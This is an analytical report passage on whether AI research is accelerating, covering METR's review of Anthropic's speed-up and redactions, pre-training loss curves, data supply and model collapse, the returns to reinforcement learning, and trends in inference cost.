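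The rise could also have been a single jump. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced the Mythos models, a larger family than its earlier Opus models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real, but he concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. He writes that the unreleased models make this explanation hard to maintain (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). When they were included, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

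dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the data well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that they are different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent information than two separate models would.

All of these estimates are above 1, so some rise is likely. Its size is much less certain. A figure of 1.4 or 1.6 is about as defensible as 1.9 on the public data alone. METR's overall judgment of "around twice" also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with that judgment, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

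### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Naam's argument allows for rapid progress as long as growing inputs drive it, so the cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress had doubled, this estimate would mean that it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

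METR thinks that other factors played a large role in late 2025, when the pace first rose, and that AI's share of the speedup has grown since. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how large that share was. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take a day or two, and that with AI's help they now test far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A late gain from reinforcement learning may also have contributed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI is mainly responsible, it must have raised researchers' own output by much more than a factor of two.

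For now, the effect comes mostly from people using AI in their research. METR says AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon.

These findings are the kind of evidence that would count against Naam, but they aren't conclusive. METR ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute. Readers can less easily rule out extra staff or extra computing power for experiments, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. The comparison also covers only two periods, so it can't show whether the pace is still rising, as a self-reinforcing loop would require, or has settled at a higher level.

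### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It did not block METR's highest-level conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still disclose where its findings depended on missing material, and published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

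Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that exactly how much was hard to say.

The redactions most weaken the evidence about bottlenecks. METR found no obvious barrier to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Chan and Huamani specify that it found no such barrier in computing power or data, which contradicts skeptics who expect one of the two to run short soon. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or how close any of them was. The finding also covers only the next year, so money, chips or electricity could still run short later.

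There are good reasons to take METR's word seriously. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, and by Mowshowitz's account its team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing the redactions.

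However, Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A reader can reasonably accept that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up and treat the factor of two as an informed estimate, but the 80% is closer to an expert opinion.

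### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's public statements moved in the same direction, though more slowly than its private ones. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

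In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

That threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models. Cotra sets out two conditions for meeting it. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

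Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts, read the published version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

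The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and does not confirm that the pace had already doubled, although it comes from the company with the best data. Anthropic also uses a stricter baseline than METR. It compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI began helping, while METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow for Anthropic, its progress could be twice as fast as METR's baseline but less than twice as fast as its earlier best.

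## Pre-training and the supply of data

The skeptics' claim that steady progress takes exponentially growing inputs is best documented for pre-training. Researchers measure progress in pre-training by the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. The average over every token (a word or word fragment) in a test text is the model's loss, also called its log-perplexity.

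### What a lower loss costs

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss L falls as a power of the training compute C:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is so small, gains are expensive. Cutting the loss by 10% takes (1/0.9)^20, or about 8.2, times as much compute. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a model with a loss of 3.0. A loss of 2.7 would then cost about $82 million, 2.43 about $680 million, and 2.19 about $5.6 billion. Each step is the same proportional improvement, at eight times the price of the one before.

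The law assumes that the developer keeps the same algorithms and the same kind of data. Better methods lower the whole curve.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a model's size from the effect of its data:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. A and B are constants, and E is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. Increasing N doesn't shrink the B term, so a developer can't fully make up for missing text by building a bigger model. Lowering the loss takes the least compute when N and D grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Since compute is proportional to N × D, a developer with 100 times the compute needs about ten times the text.

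### When the text might run out

The 2022 version of *Will we run out of data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text, probably before 2026. The 2024 revision estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that training sets would reach the size of that stock later, between 2026 and 2032. By 2024, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models as well as books and other curated collections, and that developers could reuse the same text several times.

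The forecast put the growth of training sets at about 2.4-fold a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, which matches that rate. If the largest training sets kept growing at this pace, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. A stock of 1,000 trillion would last only about 16 months longer, so even a large error in the estimated stock has a fairly small effect on when the data would run out.

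The growth rate is the more doubtful assumption. On the same trend, the largest training sets would hold nearly 150 trillion tokens by the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of theirs. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) does, however, report a statement by Anthropic's McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations would use about 18 trillion tokens. Developers often train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run, but even at 100 tokens per parameter, such a run would use only about 41 trillion.

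By this rough calculation, Anthropic was not close to using up the public stock of text. It could still have been short of text on particular subjects or text of the highest quality, and that shortage might be one reason for keeping the runs small. Kaplan's explanation for the small runs is that algorithms have improved very quickly.

### Stretching the supply

The simplest way to stretch the supply is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fades. By their formula, four passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh text, 16 passes to about 10.6 times, and no number of passes to more than about 16 times. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition,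 so that repetition can't be counted again to push back its projected dates.

Training on synthetic data, which is text written by a model, can work better than repeating existing text. In its technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot compared ten passes over one set of texts with a single pass over ten AI-written rewordings of it. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, was 23.8% with repetition and 28.9% with rewording. The rewordings added no facts, but they let the model learn the same facts from more varied text.

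Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures of natural and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, a mix of one-third reworded text and two-thirds natural web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Reworded text alone was no faster than web text, so the speedup depended on including natural text.

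There is much more data in images, audio and video than in text, but nobody knows how much of the text used in training it can replace. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that, with these included, developers might have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The fifty-fold range partly reflects uncertainty about how much a model can learn from a second of video. Even a million hours of street footage may do very little to help a model prove theorems, though it may teach the model a lot about traffic.

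Reinforcement learning produces another kind of data, because the scores that software gives a model's attempts contain information that was not in the original text. Developers can then train other models on the successful attempts. DeepSeek did this with R1 in 2025, collecting about 600,000 worked reasoning examples from an earlier version of the model. The computation needed to generate attempts also costs money.

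### Model collapse

Critics of synthetic data often warn of "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained the model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement data set, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated this for several generations. Rare content vanished first, because a finite sample omits some of it and the next model is trained only on that sample. Later generations produced repetitive nonsense. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was minor.

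In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep all the old data and add synthetic data to it. They worked out the mathematics for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model than a language model. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the original. If the data accumulates, the multiplier is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds about 1.64. Their experiments with language models followed the same pattern.

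*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed in a theoretical setting that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data may eventually stop helping. This doesn't contradict the accumulation result, since errors can stay bounded and still stop shrinking. But the theory concerns unfiltered synthetic data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob et al., 2024) found that using a reliable checker to select the best outputs can prevent the loss of performance.

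The type of synthetic text also matters. Kang and colleagues found no degradation from training on reworded web pages at the scales they tested, but mixtures containing textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch showed some of the predicted harm. Collapse is therefore a real danger for a developer that discards human text or trains on unfiltered output. Large laboratories have archives of older web pages and strong reasons to filter, so the risk of collapse is weak evidence that pre-training must stall.

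### Two laboratories publish their losses

Direct evidence on whether pre-training had stalled came late in 2026. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly to propose the loss as a basis for shared safety limits. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code held out of training. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He notes that the loss isolates what pre-training contributes, because reinforcement learning comes afterwards and does not affect it.

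The table combines OpenAI's losses with AECI scores from Anthropic, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported them.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

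These figures largely support the skeptics' account of 2023 to 2025, at least for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which the press had known as Orion. *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" and lists its price as $75 per million input tokens, against $5 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher. Its problem was that o1 had already scored even higher with no improvement in pre-training.

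Pre-training progress sped up in 2026 after a lull. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast. At the old rate, going from o3's loss to that of GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than six years. An unreleased OpenAI model from November reached a loss of 0.732. The claim that pre-training has hit a wall is therefore out of date, and Raschka had good reason to call pre-training "boring" rather than finished.

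The factor of seven is less certain than the fall itself. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. Mowshowitz mentions Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, though he doubts it himself, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. With GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. If it didn't correct for this, the change could have hidden some earlier progress, but a switch made in 2024 wouldn't explain a drop in 2026. The test also covers only code, so a developer could lower this loss by adding code to its training mix without making the model much better at predicting anything else.

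The sudden drop also has a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements, and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. Such a catch-up would not require AI to have sped up the research.

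Anthropic's curve fits this explanation fairly well. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and to 0.225 for an internal model in November. Based on those three points, the loss fell roughly twice as fast per year in the second period as in the first, a much smaller change than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's suggestion that the companies differ partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The laboratories use different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

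Loss can also fall faster without ability rising faster. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks, but they held the training text and model design constant and studied models straight after pre-training. After later training, the same loss no longer implies the same ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, ECI scores at a fixed loss have risen 52% as fast as the group's best scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). That would mean roughly half of the group's progress came from something other than better text prediction.

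Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break like OpenAI's in early 2026. In a tentative research note that Techkoll summarizes, METR staff propose that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved more in their use of tokens before 2026 and more in pre-training since, which would keep the overall trend fairly steady.

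The published curves plot loss against time, so they don't show how much compute each improvement took. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's data plotted against training compute. If the exponent of 0.05 applied to Anthropic's test text, going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss to Fable 5.2's 0.237 would take about 26 times the compute with unchanged methods. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations, better algorithms and data probably account for much of the gain. The scaling law may still hold for any one method, but it can't reliably predict how much compute further progress will take when methods are improving this quickly.

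## The cost of gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Laboratories publish even less about reinforcement learning (RL) than about pre-training, so outsiders have had to infer its returns from a few charts. In the fall of 2025, Toby Ord concluded that RL had seemed to deliver large gains for little compute only because developers started out using so little of it, and that this period was nearly over. He based his conclusion partly on how little information RL gives a model and partly on the slopes of two lines that OpenAI published.

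### How much one attempt teaches

In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, but in RL on checkable tasks it writes an entire solution and then learns only whether the solution passed. Ord quantifies the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can't learn more than that from a single token. A partly trained model can already guess a good deal from the context, and Ord thinks about 3 bits per token is realistic for most of pre-training.

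Marking an attempt as a pass or a fail provides at most one bit of information. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students, and a later version used about 23,000. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens per attempt, which would make the difference 3 million times. These estimates are optimistic because an attempt provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the average attempt provides about 0.08 bits.

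Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Much of pre-training goes toward details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful. Developers can also give partial credit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

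The information argument is a decent explanation of why RL needs so much compute, but it gives little idea of how quickly that need grows. Suppose RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training to learn the same amount. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, this moves RL's line four tenfold steps to the right without changing its slope, so each further tenfold increase in compute improves performance as much as it would in pre-training. For the argument to explain a worse slope, the information per unit of compute has to fall as training goes on. It probably does, since models tend to write longer solutions as they train, but Ord has conceded that this can explain only part of the gap he reports.

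Ord expects progress on targeted benchmarks to be weaker evidence of broad improvement than it once was. His reason is that RL mostly improves performance on the tasks developers choose, while pre-training taught models thousands of things nobody had aimed for. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML, which developers may not have trained for, fits that expectation, though it is only one benchmark.

### From two charts to a factor of a million

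When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME problems, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both cover roughly a 100-fold range of compute on a logarithmic axis. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares their slopes.

With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. With 100 times more RL compute, accuracy rose from about 33% to about 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Gaining 60 points from RL would therefore take 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times more compute. Ord treats the RL slope as exactly half the inference slope, which gives four tenfold increases and his figure of 10,000 times. In a chart from the launch of o3, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute,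 which implies about 7,400 times more compute for the same 60 points. Ord's figure is therefore rounded but reasonable for these charts.

Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times as much RL, so this matches his rule, since half of a tenfold increase on a log scale is a factor of 3.2. He found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5, which would also fit the rule if GPT-5 had received another tenfold increase in RL. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it did, so this comparison is weak support.

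To get from there to the cost of a whole GPT generation, Ord needs three assumptions:

1. Each generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, took about 100 times more pre-training compute.
2. A 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Ord takes this from a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson.
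3. Any gain takes twice as many tenfold steps of RL as of inference, so the three steps in 1,000 become six, or 1,000,000.

Ord calls the result an educated guess. Small errors change it greatly because they affect the exponent. Using the unrounded slopes from the o1 charts would give about 285,000 instead of a million, and if RL were as efficient as inference, the result would be 1,000. The second assumption also relies heavily on evidence from board games, and the third applies a slope from contest mathematics to a step that improved nearly everything a model did.

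The forecast depends equally on how much RL compute developers started with. The table shows how a tenfold increase in RL compute affects total training compute, with pre-training compute set at 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from ten times more RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 9.2-fold |

Ord estimates that developers had scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their training costs, and that the next millionfold increase would multiply total training costs by about a million. In July 2025 xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training, on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Ord calculates that a further gain as large as the jump between GPT generations would require replacing each of those GPUs with five data centers the size of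 the whole cluster, and would use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

That part of the argument is hard to dispute because it depends little on the exact slope. Once RL makes up most of the cost of training, a developer can't keep increasing RL spending tenfold every few months. In the original October version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected a further tenfold increase to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5. In November he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. He thought cheap RL scaling would be over after that.

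### A controlled study of RL compute

OpenAI's charts can't separate the amount of RL from the many other things the company may have changed along the way. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the experiment under controlled conditions, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For most of it they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these and measured how often the model solved them, averaging 16 attempts at each. The pass rate R rose with RL compute C along an S-curve:

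R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. For ScaleRL, the team's best recipe, B was about 2. With B at 2, a fourfold increase in compute, from half of M to twice M, takes the model from 20% to 80% of its total gain. Another fourfold increase takes it to 98.5%.

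The curves predicted later results well. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. ScaleRL's ceiling was a pass rate of 0.61 ± 0.02 across three repeated runs.

The ceilings rose when the team changed the training setup, so they are less discouraging than they first appear beside Ord's straight line, on which more compute always improves performance. The software that generates a model's attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which disturbs the training. When the team used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling of an early recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A larger model overtook the small one's performance with a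 sixth of the RL compute, which suggests that better pre-training makes RL more effective.

Each ceiling also comes from training repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, so part of the plateau may reflect a shortage of new ones. The researchers did not test RL for agents, which they leave to future work. Their results are therefore good evidence that RL has diminishing returns for a given model and method, but poor evidence about when a large laboratory's RL will stop being worthwhile.

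Better methods could also change the slope that Ord's estimate depends on. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, notes that ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, DeepSeek's widely used RL method. If OpenAI had doubled its slope since o1, Ord's 10,000 would drop to roughly 100 and his million to roughly 1,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that Khatri's team used far less compute than OpenAI. Still, OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny share of training costs, so its methods have likely improved somewhat since then.

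The best method may depend on the compute budget. In *To Critic or Not to Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with PPO, an older method that trains a second network to judge how promising an attempt is. In more than 1,200 training runs, the second network tended to be worth the extra compute when budgets were small, but with large budgets GRPO could match PPO using less compute.

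*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the reach of most research budgets, and that until then a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits about as well as an S-curve. This supports Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts. But forecasts from such fits were highly reliable only up to twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning, while Ord's estimate for a GPT-sized step extrapolates by a factor of a million.

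### What has happened since the forecast

Ord's forecast is now about a year old, and progress has not slowed. On a page it updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI scores have risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

This is evidence against Ord's more pessimistic claims, but it doesn't show that RL compute kept producing gains at the old rate. On Epoch AI's figures, o1 scored about 142.7 and o3 about 147.1, a gain of 4.4 points for roughly ten times the RL compute. At that rate, gaining 14 points in a single year would take more than three further tenfold increases, or well over 1,000 times the RL compute, which no laboratory could have paid for. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that growth went into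 RL, a fourfold annual increase would take about 20 months to reach a factor of ten.

So either RL has become much more efficient since o3 or much of the gain came from somewhere else, and probably both are true. OpenAI's pre-training loss began falling several times faster in early 2026, after Ord had written that pre-training had stalled. His worry that developers were losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence now looks premature, although his doubts about getting progress from RL compute alone may well be right.

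There is little public evidence on how much compute developers now use for RL. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that major capability gains were coming from increases in RL compute. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog and not an ideal source, reports that the coding company Cursor said its Composer 1.5 model used more compute after pre-training than during it. By comparison, Khatri and colleagues put the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete training of this kind at the frontier is rapidly becoming unaffordable for researchers without large budgets. Outsiders would expect to see roughly this if RL were no longer cheap, even with the frontier still advancing.

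### What longer reasoning costs to run

Ord thinks RL's main achievement was to teach models to make good use of longer reasoning. As an example, he compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from 3.6. When both used the same number of tokens, 3.7 was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times longer.

Using 30 times as many tokens makes each answer cost about 30 times as much to produce, and a developer can't spread this cost across its customers as it can the cost of training. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, so nearly all of the extra cost came from running them. Epoch AI agrees that RL's gains come largely from longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps regardless of the model.

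*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes some recent models that keep improving with more inference compute than they ever used on one task in training. If that holds up, developers can train on shorter, cheaper attempts and still get results on long tasks, which would weaken Ord's information argument. It would also raise the cost of running the hardest tasks.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates what AI agents cost per hour of work. It defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. Ord read the costs off a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the money spent per task. Each model's hourly cost was lowest at a particular task length, and these minimums ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with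 about $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply near the limits of the models' abilities. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, on tasks it fails half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable spending, and that practical use will increasingly lag behind the reported horizons. He cautions that METR had estimated the prices in his data for OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower.

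Anders Cairns Woodruff used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, he took the tasks it completed that were close in length to its 50% horizon, and divided the cost of the AI's tokens by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For current frontier models the ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew. He also counted a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human price. Even when that fraction was 1/32, the horizon doubled about every three months.

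Woodruff's explanation for the disagreement is convincing. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than that horizon. To reach a given horizon on METR's chart, the budget per task has to be large enough for those long tasks, but Ord divides that budget by the shorter horizon, which overstates the hourly cost. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Woodruff estimates that the method overstates costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model, an error large and uneven enough to hide a real trend or create a false one.

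Woodruff's own figure is biased in the other direction, because the tasks a model completes are likely to be the cheap ones. Including failed attempts raised the ratios for some of OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't produce an upward trend. A low price per attempt also doesn't help with tasks the model can't do, such as the one-third of tasks near its horizon that GPT-5 failed every time, and somebody has to check which attempts succeeded. Still, Woodruff's answer to the narrower question of whether hourly costs were rising is more credible, because he has more models and better data.

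### Dearer frontier, cheaper abilities

The price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly, whatever the most advanced models cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

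Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it had slowed to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower estimate, with prices falling 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI had earlier reported falls of 9- to 900-fold, but it measured the price per token, which doesn't count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors subsidize today's prices. Gundlach and colleagues partly address this by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so hosts have less room to charge above cost. After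 removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold annual fall to better methods, which is a safer estimate of technical progress than 13-fold.

Epoch AI's reply to Ord gives an example in which such savings came from using fewer tokens. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost of reaching that score fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five per year.

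Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year over the period covered by their price data. This is compatible with falling prices, because each year's best model does something no earlier model could. In their example, the price of inference falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the last one.

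Suppose, for example, that the price of any given ability falls by a factor of ten each year, while each year's hardest new task costs three times as much as the previous year's did when it was new.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, first possible in year 1 | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| Task B, first possible in year 2 | – | $300 | $30 |
| Task C, first possible in year 3 | – | – | $900 |

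The price falls sharply along each row, while the cost of the newest task rises from $100 to $900. Ord is describing the rising cost of the newest tasks, and Roodman and Bye are describing the falling price within each row.

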